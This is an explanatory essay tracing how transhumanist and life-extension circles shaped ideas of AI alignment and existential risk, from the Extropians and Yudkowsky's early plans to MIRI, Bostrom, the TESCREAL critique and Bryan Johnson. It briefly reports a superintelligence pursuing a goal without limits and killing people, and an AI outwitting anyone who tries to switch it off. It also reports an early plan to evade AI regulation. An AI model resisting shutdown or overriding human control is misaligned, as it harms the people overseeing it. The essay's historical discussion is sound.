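# How life-extension and transhumanist movements frame AI alignment and existential risk

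## Ageing, superintelligence and the meaning of survival

Members of the life-extension movement hold that medicine can and should bring ageing under control. Transhumanism is a wider movement whose members hold that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. Many life-extension advocates are transhumanists, though many are not. Writers in both movements took an early interest in artificial intelligence because they thought it might cure ageing in time to save them, but might also kill everyone, including them.

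### What life extension asks for

The case for life extension starts from the claim that ageing is damage, which can be repaired. Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist and one of the movement's best-known advocates, defines ageing as the damage a body does to itself in the course of running normally, as Varsity's *Aubrey de Grey* reports. He thinks doctors could maintain cells and tissues the way a mechanic keeps a vintage car on the road, by replacing parts before they fail, without redesigning the engine. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) says that the damage that matters falls into seven categories, and he names a foreseeable therapy for each.

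If that is right, a death from old age resembles a death from a neglected disease, and advocates count it as one. In Vice's *Meet Aubrey de Grey, the Researcher Who Wants to Cure Old Age*, de Grey said that old age kills 100,000 people a day and that he saves that many lives for each day he brings the cure forward. The Vitalists, a group that Nathan Cheng and Adam Gries launched in 2023, have made the same idea their creed. Their declaration, reproduced in *Meet the Vitalists*, describes death as "humanity's core problem" and ageing as its main cause. Cheng tells audiences that defeating death should come above every other social and political goal.

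The treatments that would do this do not yet exist. Biologists can lengthen the lives of some animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts that silencing a single gene nearly doubles a worm's lifespan. But many biologists want something more modest for people. *Ethics of a long life*, a German article, separates the biology of ageing from any project of radical life extension and treats talk of thousand-year lives as a distraction from nearer problems. Eric Verdin, who directs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging in California, had planned to speak at the Vitalists' event, but he told the reporter who followed them that he had "very different ideas in terms of what's doable".

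No therapy yet extends life by decades, but advocates hope to live for centuries by reaching longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. No single therapy would then have to add much time, as long as new ones kept arriving before the earlier gains ran out.

De Grey's original version concerned death rates. At the ages when most people die, the chance of dying within the year rises by about 10% with each birthday. Suppose a woman of 75 has a 3% chance of dying this year. At 76 she would ordinarily face 3.3%, but if medicine has meanwhile cut death rates at every age by 10%, she faces 2.97%, and her risk has stopped rising. If death rates fall any faster, her risk declines as she gets older. De Grey argued that a first round of therapies that added about 20 years of life could be enough to start this process,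 since the people who received it would live to receive the second.

Actual progress is far short of that. According to *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, life expectancy in the United States rose from about 45 years in 1900 to a little over 77, or roughly a quarter of a year per calendar year. The gains have slowed, and these figures are for life expectancy at birth, which rises considerably when fewer infants die. De Grey himself wrote in 2004 that effective therapies were probably at least 25 years away and could be 100. On the longer estimate, nearly everyone reading him then would die before the therapies arrived. A machine that could do a century of biology in ten years would have an obvious appeal to someone in that position.

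### What transhumanism adds

Transhumanists also want longer lives, but they want other enhancements as well. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" to mean humanity transcending itself while remaining human. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the modern agenda as making enhancement safely available to everyone, through drugs for memory and mood, genetic engineering, and closer links between people and computers. A life-extension advocate can be content once an 80-year-old has the body of a 25-year-old, while a transhumanist may also want abilities that no 25-year-old has. The most radical possibility is the posthuman, a being descended from or made by humans whose capacities far exceed those of any present human.

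The most radical proposal is uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. In Bostrom's description, technicians would first scan the brain, perhaps in thin slices under a microscope. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a very powerful computer. If it worked, the person's memories and personality would continue as software, in a robot body or a virtual world. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) considers uploading more central to the movement than any improvement of the body, since transhumanists tend to regard the mind as information that need not stay in a biological body.

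De Grey, for example, wants healthy biological life. He dislikes the label "transhumanist" because it makes ordinary medical research sound weird, and he insists that he works on health, with long life as a side effect. In *Interview with Aubrey de Grey*, he told Achermann that medicine will probably reach escape velocity before anyone can upload a mind, and that there would then be little reason to upload one. Still, when Vice asked whether he would upload himself, he said he was enjoying his "body of meat" but would take other hardware over not existing.

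De Grey and the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth both want to avoid death, but de Grey treats uploading as a last resort, while Hayworth wants it for its own sake. Hayworth's *Killed by Bad Philosophy* imagines the year 2110, when people routinely upload their minds and swap their biological bodies for much better ones. The grandchildren of Hayworth's generation wonder why their grandparents refused to preserve their brains. They conclude that their grandparents died because of a philosophical mistake, never having quite accepted that people are physical machines.

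People with these different aims have mixed for decades. Cryonics, which means preserving legally dead people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, was an early meeting place. Farman describes how it drew in biologists, space enthusiasts, science-fiction writers and computer scientists who became the core of the transhumanist movement. MIT Technology Review reports that a Florida church that bills itself as transhumanist is in practice a gathering spot for life extensionists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper, and has argued that slowing ageing is morally urgent. De Grey has made his case on a platform for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort.

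"Community" here means overlapping circles with many members in common and no agreed doctrine. The circles are small. The World Transhumanist Association had about 3,000 members when Bostrom wrote his history. They came from more than 100 countries, but Farman calls the movement overwhelmingly white and mostly Anglo-American, which matters when its members speak for humanity.

### Superintelligence, alignment and existential risk

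Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is superhuman only at chess, while a superintelligence would also outperform chemists, generals and fund managers at their work. The statistician I. J. Good explained in 1965 why such a machine might arrive suddenly. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, which could design another. According to Bostrom's history, some transhumanists consider a rapid takeoff likely, while others expect no very sudden change.

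Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. A system can instead pursue whatever it is rewarded for, as when a child who is paid by the page for homework writes in larger letters to fill more pages. This gap matters more with a powerful machine, and correcting it afterwards may be impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the problem, argued that simple rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would have deadly unintended consequences. He proposed that designers build an AI that works out what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect.

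An existential risk is one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. This covers more than extinction. Under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, humanity would survive but lose most of what it might have achieved. Life-extension writers sometimes use similar words for something else. Fight Aging!'s *Personal Survival and Swimming Against the Cultural Currents* calls slow research on ageing an "existential threat", though it endangers each person now alive rather than the species.

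### The shared premise

Most of the people in these circles who write about AI accept, in some form, that superintelligence could end ageing or end everyone. Cryonics Magazine (2024) ran an essay on the prospect under the title "Deliverance versus Doomsday". The hopeful half goes as follows in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*: an aligned superintelligence would speed up biology enough to cure diseases and restore the old to youthful health, with no need for uploading or anything else so exotic. For the fearful half he cites Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a demand for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. One could equally maintain, Bostrom replies, that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", at the present rate of some 170,000 people a day. (His figure covers deaths of every kind, and de Grey's 100,000 only those from ageing.)

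The claims that AI could reverse human ageing and that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone are both predictions about machines that do not yet exist. People who take both possibilities seriously still come to opposite conclusions about what to do. They disagree about whose survival counts, how much risk is worth taking, and what would count as surviving.

### Where people who accept the premise divide

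Whose survival counts depends on an old dispute in moral philosophy. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. A couple who decide against a third child have deprived nobody, because that child never exists. The impersonal view also counts possible future people, so the absence of the happy life the child would have led is a real, if modest, loss. Most people can decide how many children to have without knowing which view is right.

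The difference between the person-affecting and impersonal views matters more when the subject is extinction. If a machine killed everyone tomorrow, the person-affecting view would count some eight billion deaths, all of people who would eventually have died anyway unless ageing were cured. The impersonal view would also count the loss of every later generation, which could be far larger. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, usually take the impersonal view and will accept long delays for a little more safety. In the debate about when to build superintelligence, the person-affecting view concerns people alive now, who have limited time left. *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of a reading group on an earlier book by Bostrom, already states that this view favours speed. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts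 it as one perspective among several. Introducing the paper on a discussion forum, he stressed that it leaves out other factors that matter for deciding which timeline would be best overall.

Even people who care only about those now alive have to decide how much risk to accept that launching superintelligence will kill everyone. Bostrom compares the decision to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the patient has a few months to live and faces a small but growing daily risk of death. With it, he may die during the operation or gain many years. He could also wait for a better surgeon, if he thinks he will live long enough. Bostrom's paper turns this comparison into a mathematical model of when to launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier calculation, expressed surprise at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble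 for humanity, and concern that selfish people who valued their own survival should gamble more.

People who want to live still disagree about whether to speed up the development of superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, writing at 58, thinks the race to superintelligence may kill him before he is 65, and he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. He and Bostrom are both concerned with the survival of people alive today. Much of the disagreement between such writers is about how likely catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce the risk.

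What would count as surviving is the hardest of the three to settle. According to Bryan Caplan's account in Foresight Institute's *Cryonics and Philosophy of Mind*, his colleague, the economist Robin Hanson, did not care about biological survival and wanted his neurons preserved only well enough to upload himself into a computer. Caplan objected that an upload would be a simulation, not Hanson. Hanson answered that it would be him if the simulation were accurate enough. In Econlib's *I don’t want to achieve immortality through my work*, Caplan replied that if a person is whatever he defines as himself, Hanson could skip cryonics and identify with his Y-chromosome or his writings. Hanson responded that there are limits to what one can choose to identify with.

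Others take firm positions. Holden Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes' *What counts as death* that he would not mind being vaporised and copied elsewhere, which he would think of as teleporting. *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat* expresses its author's doubt that he would care about his copy, which might make a useful ally but would probably feel entitled to all his belongings. The question is already practical for people who have signed up for cryonics. Some would accept a running emulation as survival, while others want their own brain repaired. Fight Aging!'s *A Copy of the Self* advises the latter to put their wishes on record, because whoever revives them might otherwise scan the brain and throw it away.

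The same puzzle arises for the species. If humanity's descendants are posthuman, it is unclear whether humanity has survived or been replaced. The doubt is greater under machine succession, in which AI systems replace humanity, an outcome some people regard as acceptable or good. Transhumanists have also tended to worry about humanity remaining human. Farman points out that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a future in which human life continues in some form but never becomes posthuman.

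## How transhumanist forums produced the idea of existential risk from AI

Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks came out of some fifteen years of argument among people who knew one another through small magazines, conferences and email. The English writer Samuel Butler had already warned in 1863 that machines might replace humanity, and recommended giving them up. By 1970 I. J. Good was warning that a machine cleverer than its makers might outwit anyone who tried to switch it off. Neither warning led to a field of research. People in the transhumanist forums who badly wanted superintelligence took up the same worry, named it and founded organisations to work on it.

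### Cryonics, nanotechnology and the Extropians

Robert Ettinger launched cryonics with his 1962 book *The Prospect of Immortality*. He reasoned that chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures, so freezing could preserve a body until medicine improved. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and the public learned how badly ice crystals damage cells. Anyone who still hoped for revival needed some idea of how a future doctor might repair that damage.

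Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was the first book-length account of molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build or repair things by arranging their atoms. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom writes that a mature version might abolish most disease and ageing, reanimate cryonics patients, and rapidly produce vast arsenals. People who had signed up to be frozen therefore had a personal stake in a technology that might also kill everyone. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute the same year to prepare the world for nanotechnology, though the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley later argued that Drexler's machines were impossible. AI safety organisations would also work on the dangers of a technology that nobody yet knew how to build.

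Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. More had changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving. His principles for the movement included boundless expansion, dynamic optimism and "spontaneous order" (a libertarian ideal he later replaced with "open society"), but none concerned danger.

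Bostrom thinks the institute's email list probably mattered more than its conferences, and many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s. The regulars included Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg. Subscribers had agreed to keep messages sent before 1998 private, and only some of the early ones are now public, so it is hard to tell who first raised a particular worry about AI there.

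### Racing to the Singularity

In these circles, "the Singularity" usually meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which nobody could predict what would happen. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did the most to spread the idea. In *The Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also asked whether humanity could avoid this or, failing that, guide events so as to survive.

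Yudkowsky, Vinge's most energetic reader, did not take up the question of survival at first. He read a sentence about the Singularity in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the Extropians, he recalled agreeing with it at once and then knowing how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, aged 17, he told the list about a new web page called "Staring into the Singularity". His announcement, *Sites* (1996), described the page as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. At the time, he assumed that greater intelligence brought greater morality, so a superintelligence would be good without anyone having to make it so.

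Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself repeatedly until it was more intelligent. He set 2010 as the target and said that 2005 would be better. He was in a hurry because he considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He thought a sufficiently powerful superhuman mind could prevent that, so humanity had to build one before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar case for rushing.

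The plan already contained something close to the later concept of existential risk. Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, since this would permanently prevent the Singularity. A war that killed billions would probably count as "at least a partial failure". So he was thinking about extinction before he worried about AI, and his fear of extinction made him want AI sooner.

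He wrote that the easiest path required politicians not to interfere and supercomputer vendors to either believe in the project or turn a blind eye when the time came to run the final program. He said supporters should be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI or, if those attempts succeeded, to evade the rules. He thought certain laws might force the programmers to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

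The first message on SL4, a mailing list for transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks, went out in February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. (*Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction* places him on SL4 in 1999, perhaps through confusion with his earlier list for "Singularitarians".) In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, whom he had met on the Extropians' list. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges on its website that its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its first official mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving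 Artificial Intelligence", but the founders did not yet appreciate how hard it would be to make AI friendly.

### The turn to safety

The institute took about three years to change course. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a machine mind would benefit the world and described how designers might give it benevolent goals. He warned that its psychology would probably differ from a person's. But he later said that he had still treated this work as insurance against an unlikely case, and had not admitted that his earlier plan was a mistake.

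Yudkowsky dates the real break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would have done, if they were coherent enough to do anything. He had stopped believing that a superintelligence would follow human morality of its own accord. If it would not, only a small share of the minds that people could build would be safe, and a builder who did not understand the problem should expect to fail to build one of them. Other would-be builders told him that he could not know their designs would fail. He thought this was like asking how anyone could be sure of not winning the lottery.

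He also stopped arguing that if a careful project waited, a careless one would get there first. He now thought that even the best available project could kill everyone, because being better than its rivals would not make it safe. He traces his earlier views to an emotional failure. He wore a seat belt and understood that he could die, but he had grown up regarding the future as indestructible. Even after accepting that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he believed that if humanity survived, it would reach the Singularity, and that the Singularity would be too intelligent to go wrong. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew that it was safe. This meant telling people that he was not ready to write code, which lowered his standing among researchers who wanted to see programs.

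Yudkowsky wrote this memoir six years after the event, when his organisation had come to depend on its lesson, but the institute's records fit it reasonably well. The institute began developing Flare, a programming language for building a superhuman AI, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. MIRI dates Yudkowsky's realisation to somewhere between 2000 and 2003, and says it changed its own research after that. It seems fair to date his realisation to late 2002 and the institute's change to 2003.

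For at least ten years after turning to safety, the institute was still prepared to build superintelligence, but later and more carefully. As late as 2013, according to Timelines, its mission provided for it to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence" if necessary. Some readers thought this approach would lose the race to build AI. In the comments on the 2008 essay, someone whom another reader addresses as Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, objected that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI. A group that insisted on solving friendliness first would therefore probably not be the first to build one. The other reader replied that there was no point in getting to a bad outcome sooner.

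### The World Transhumanist Association and "Existential Risks"

Bostrom, meanwhile, was trying to make transhumanism respectable. He and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to unite transhumanists of all political views and to get away from what critics saw as the "cultishness" of some earlier gatherings. The association published a scholarly online journal, the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. In March 2002, a few months before Yudkowsky's change of mind, the journal published the field's founding paper, Bostrom's "Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards".

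Bostrom sorted the risks into four classes, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends. "Bangs" are sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth. In a "crunch", human life goes on but permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things that people value. Three of the four definitions refer to posthumanity, which most people would find an unusual basis for classifying disasters.

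AI appears mainly among the bangs, as "badly programmed superintelligence". Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put this one fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which everyone may be living. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine's makers gave it a goal without the limits a human would have taken for granted, and it was powerful enough to carry the goal out, so it could kill without malice. AI also appears among the shrieks, where a superintelligence with flawed goals leaves its descendants a poorer future than they might have had.

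As a remedy, Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that could reduce the hazards of others and slowing the dangerous ones, rather than asking people to stop developing them.

Not every transhumanist welcomed the idea. In 2004 members of the movement set up a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), and an essay on its site calls Bostrom's conception "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treats risk as a threat. By contrast, IEET's *Rational Capitulationism* builds on Bostrom's observation that the number of civilisation-ending scenarios has grown since the Second World War. It raises the possibility that the total risk could one day rise so steeply that self-destruction becomes virtually certain, a hypothesis it labels highly speculative.

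### Speaking without transhumanist words

The Singularity Institute described its purpose in less exotic terms over time. In 2007 it promised to develop "safe, stable" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By 2010 it wanted, among other things, to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technological advances. In December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and in January 2013 the institute renamed itself MIRI. On his website, Yudkowsky advises readers to forget the word "Singularity", which he says has acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He explains the issue using Good's "intelligence explosion" instead.

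MIRI's present public statement on extinction shows how far the language has moved since 2002.

| | Bostrom's 2002 paper | MIRI's current statement |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Earth-originating intelligent life and its potential | Human survival |
| Place of AI | One entry in a long list, behind nanotechnology and nuclear war | The whole subject |
| How likely | At least 25% for all existential risks together | Human extinction is the default outcome |
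| Failing to become posthuman | A catastrophe in its own right | Plays no part |
| Remedy | Change the order in which technologies arrive | Stop AI development until someone has solved alignment |

A person who finds posthumans repellent, or has never heard of them, could sign MIRI's statement, but several pages of the 2002 paper depend on the idea of posthumans. MIRI's claim is also stronger and easier to dispute, because it concerns one technology and gives extinction as the expected result.

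According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want humanity to enhance its own intelligence, perhaps through uploading, and then let smarter "(trans)humans" work out alignment. So the leaders of an organisation that calls for a halt to AI still want at least part of what the Extropians wanted. They have dropped transhumanist language from their main public message, and outsiders disagree about how to interpret this.

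### A change of mind or a change of packaging

In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier (2021) treats transhumanism as several visions of the future that share some adherents. She examines mostly American writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence since the 1960s and finds three kinds of posthuman future, which differ over who or what drives history. In the future she calls Promethean, the main role belongs to free individuals who remake themselves with technology. In the spontaneous future, it belongs to the market, which organises knowledge that no planner could hold. The scalar future depends on rationally adding up everyone's interests over the long term. She argues that all three are attempts to think about unprecedented change in the terms of postwar liberalism.

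In this scheme, More's self-transformation fits best with the Promethean future and his "spontaneous order" with the market. Bostrom's catalogue of risks, with its concern for the whole future of intelligent life, is closest to the scalar one. If so, the move to existential risk brought in a different view of politics, in which somebody has to look after the interests of the whole. Taillandier's second essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, supports this. It distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative versions of the posthuman, and traces a change in narratives from revolutionary change, to the ethical use of enhancement, to reducing existential risk so as to preserve intelligence and civilisation, an emphasis on preservation that was not typical of the Extropians.

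Mollie Gleiberman, who studies development policy at the University of Antwerp, thinks much less has changed. She argues in *Effective Altruism* (2023) that transhumanists turned their optimism about technology into talk of safety while continuing to promote the same technologies. Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy document by James Hughes, a sociologist and the association's secretary. Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and embrace government action to make the new technologies safe and fairly distributed. He expected this to win them public support.

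Gleiberman coins the word "transhumanitarianism" for what followed, which she says has two branches. One presents the technologies as a way of saving lives. Examples include de Grey's arithmetic of daily deaths and a 2002 appeal in which the Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. The other branch stresses catastrophe and the welfare of future generations. Its central text is Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", on the value of all the lives the future might contain. On her account, effective altruists later took over this second branch under the name of longtermism. She compares the emphasis on danger to an inoculation, arguing that advocates protect their project from attack by admitting its faults in advance. She also notes that Bostrom told an interviewer it would be "a huge tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence.

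She is right that the long-term hopes are continuous, and the Hughes document shows that at least one leading transhumanist saw safety as a way to gain allies. But the chronology counts against the idea that rebranding explains the concern with safety. Vinge was asking about survival in 1993, *Creating Friendly AI* dates from 2001, and Bostrom's paper appeared in early 2002 in a journal that few people outside the movement would have read. Yudkowsky's decision to stop writing code lost him prestige among the people whose opinion he cared about, which suggests that he didn't make it for publicity.

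Gleiberman also wrote that effective altruists consider a halt or ban on superintelligence wrong-headed, which fits Bostrom much better than it fits MIRI now. MIRI once planned to evade regulation and now asks for AI development to stop, so it has nearly reversed its programme for the coming decades. Gleiberman could correctly reply that MIRI wants the halt only until somebody solves alignment, and that its long-term goal has not changed. Whether "the agenda stayed the same" therefore depends on whether the agenda means what people finally hope for or what they want governments and companies to do next.

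### The TESCREAL critique and Becker's book

The best-known attack on this tradition comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe, and "rationalism" here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason.) In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they argue that the seven form a single bundle, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both serve to justify that race, while companies' existing systems harm people who had no say in building them. They also argue, independently of the history, that nobody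 can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so engineers should build tools with a defined purpose.

In an interview with Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres also says that the concept of existential risk was bound up with transhumanism from the start and that its first definition was, in effect, anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. This is a fair description of the classes of risk in the 2002 paper but only loosely fits its definition, which refers to lost potential without mentioning posthumans. Someone could accept that definition and think humanity's potential lies in something other than becoming posthuman.

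The two sides start from many of the same facts about eugenics. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom writes that American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and that the German programme ended in mass murder. He concludes that a centrally imposed vision of a better world is dangerous, and stresses that transhumanists value individual liberty. Gebru and Torres reply that parents and customers can rank human beings by supposed quality just as governments did, and they treat voluntary eugenics as a second wave of the same movement. That is a serious objection to some enhancement proposals, but it has little bearing on whether a badly programmed superintelligence would kill people.

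Hughes and Eli Sennesh had answered an earlier form of the critique in a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They regard the acronym as the basis of a conspiracy theory that groups together people who disagree and leaves out the long tradition of left-wing thinkers who also hoped technology would free humanity from toil and disease. Hughes is an interested party, but he is also something of a counterexample, since he spent years arguing for government regulation and against the libertarians in his own movement.

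Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, covers many of the same topics in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that superintelligence is a fantasy, that space settlement is hopeless, and that humanity's worst problems are social ones, which more technology or more "intelligence" is unlikely to solve. He attributes the opposing views to the leaders of Silicon Valley and "their kept futurists".

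In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of Becker's book and one other, Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of inconsistency. He argues that if superintelligence is impossible, nobody needs heavy regulation to prevent companies from building it. This objection applies only to someone who wants the regulation because a superintelligence would be dangerous. A company can waste electricity, exploit workers and mislead investors while pursuing a machine that will never exist, and a government might reasonably restrain it on those grounds. Ćirković also argues that no future, Becker's included, is possible unless humanity manages the risk of extinction. Becker could agree and still deny that AI is one of the risks.

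Ćirković is not a neutral reviewer. He co-edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom, and he calls Becker's work a pamphlet. But his review complicates the view that the TESCREAL movements share a single doctrine. He passionately defends transhumanism and the study of existential risk, yet he dismisses the claim that AI will exterminate humanity as "unsupported nonsense", with a reference to Yudkowsky and Soares. He prefers Hanson's view that advanced AIs would be humanity's descendants. Veterans of the same small community now disagree with each other about AI more than many of their critics disagree with either side.

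### What an origin can show

Even if every historical claim in these critiques is correct, including the descent from eugenics, it does not follow that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals is harmless. People can discover something real while pursuing a mistaken aim, and Bostrom mentions that alchemists discovered new dyes while searching for an elixir of life. Finding out whether advanced AI might kill everyone requires examining the machines and the arguments, rather than who belonged to a mailing list in 1996.

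The origin of a belief matters to anyone who relies on other people's judgement. For an outsider who cannot assess the technical case, the alarm of so many clever people is much weaker evidence than it seems if most of them picked it up from the same few websites, because their judgements are then far from independent. They also selected themselves, since few people join a list about the Singularity unless they already expect enormous changes. But Butler, Good and, in 1951, Alan Turing arrived at versions of the worry decades before the forums existed. Yudkowsky reached it against his own hopes, after years of working for the opposite conclusion, which gives his view some weight. However, the change also gave him a cause and eventually a large audience, and Gleiberman rightly notes that announcing a crisis gives power to those who claim to have the solution.

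Funding helps explain why the idea survived more than why anyone believed it. The technology investor Peter Thiel matched donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005 to 2006, and according to Timelines he and later his foundation remained important funders until 2015. The sums were modest at first. In 2009 two former employees stole nearly $119,000, which was more than Thiel's whole match. A few rich enthusiasts could keep such an organisation going even if universities took no interest in its subject. Their donations can hardly explain its central conclusion, which Yudkowsky had reached three years before Thiel's match began. Gleiberman's suspicion is more reasonable for later years, when some of the movement's funders were also investing in AI and had a financial interest in which remedies were considered. Even then, the same suspicion could apply to the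 movement's critics. Ćirković observes that Becker, who complains about futurists supported by rich patrons, wrote his own book with a grant from a foundation named after a rich industrialist.

The forums neglected the question of whether superintelligence should be built at all. *The Plan to Singularity* treats the public chiefly as a source of interference. In it, Yudkowsky raises the ethics of leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory but calls the question "somewhat moot" because everyone will hear about the Singularity eventually. He does not consider whether people might be entitled to refuse it. Gleiberman finds the same gap in Bostrom's writing. On his reading, Bostrom holds that superintelligence will arrive unless a cataclysm destroys humanity first, which leaves only the question of how to make it go well. People who had wanted superintelligence since adolescence, some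 hoping it would save their lives, were not well placed to ask whether anyone should build it. Butler had suggested doing without such machines as early as 1863, but the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded did not ask the world to stop building them until more than a decade after its turn to safety.

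## "Don't Die": from personal survival to species survival

Bryan Johnson, probably the best-known life-extension advocate of the 2020s, shares the Extropians' assumption that superintelligence is coming and asks what people should want when it arrives. Johnson is an American entrepreneur who sold his payments company to PayPal for $800 million in 2013 and now spends about $2 million a year trying to slow his own ageing. Reporters tend to write about the pills, the 11 a.m. dinners and the blood exchange with his teenage son. Johnson regards all this as an advertisement for a moral philosophy he calls "Don't Die", which he says he is promoting because of AI. In Bankless' *Bryan Johnson* (2025), a podcast interview, he calls what people do with AI "literally the only question that matters".

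In 2023, Bryan Johnson put his "Don't Die" philosophy into four rules: don't die, don't kill each other, don't destroy the planet, and don't underestimate aligning with AI (Thompson Payton, 2023, *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again*). He added that nothing else matters. By November 2025 he had changed the fourth rule to "align AI with don't die". The 2023 wording could mean that people should adapt to AI, while the later wording means that AI should adopt a human goal.

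### The argument step by step

Johnson argues mostly through stories and thought experiments, but across his interviews the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody wants to die right now. People disagree about almost everything else, but nearly everyone shares this aim.
2. Superintelligence is close, and it will change life so much that nobody can say anything useful about what comes afterwards.
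3. Profit, status and power, the aims that now guide society, are therefore unreliable guides. Staying alive is the only aim in which people can still have confidence.
4. So existence should be the highest value for each person, for societies and for the planet.
5. AI should hold the same value, and it will learn to do so if people live by it.

In Solana's *DON'T DIE*, an interview from January 2024, Johnson says that everyone already plays the "Don't Die" game by looking both ways before crossing the road, wearing a seatbelt and throwing out mouldy food. He then imagines asking Homo erectus, a million years ago, to describe the future. Homo erectus would predict more foraging and could not mention antibiotics or radio waves. Johnson thinks people today are in the same position relative to superintelligence, and he concludes that the only intelligent thing they can say about the future is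 that they don't want to die.

He also offers his own body as a demonstration. He told Solana that he had decided to "become the goal alignment problem" by giving his 35 trillion cells a single objective. A team of 30 health professionals measured his organs, and an algorithm based on their measurements now determines what he eats and when he sleeps, regardless of what he wants. He concludes that a species might organise itself around one goal as he has.

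The comparison is weak because Johnson chose the goal for all his cells, but nobody is in a position to choose one for eight billion people. His experiment also consists of a person obeying an algorithm, whereas AI alignment is meant to make algorithms follow human goals. Even within his own body, the alignment is incomplete. In July 2026 Johnson announced that he has autoimmune atrophic gastritis, a rare disorder in which, as Gasda (2026) describes it, the stomach lining consumes itself.

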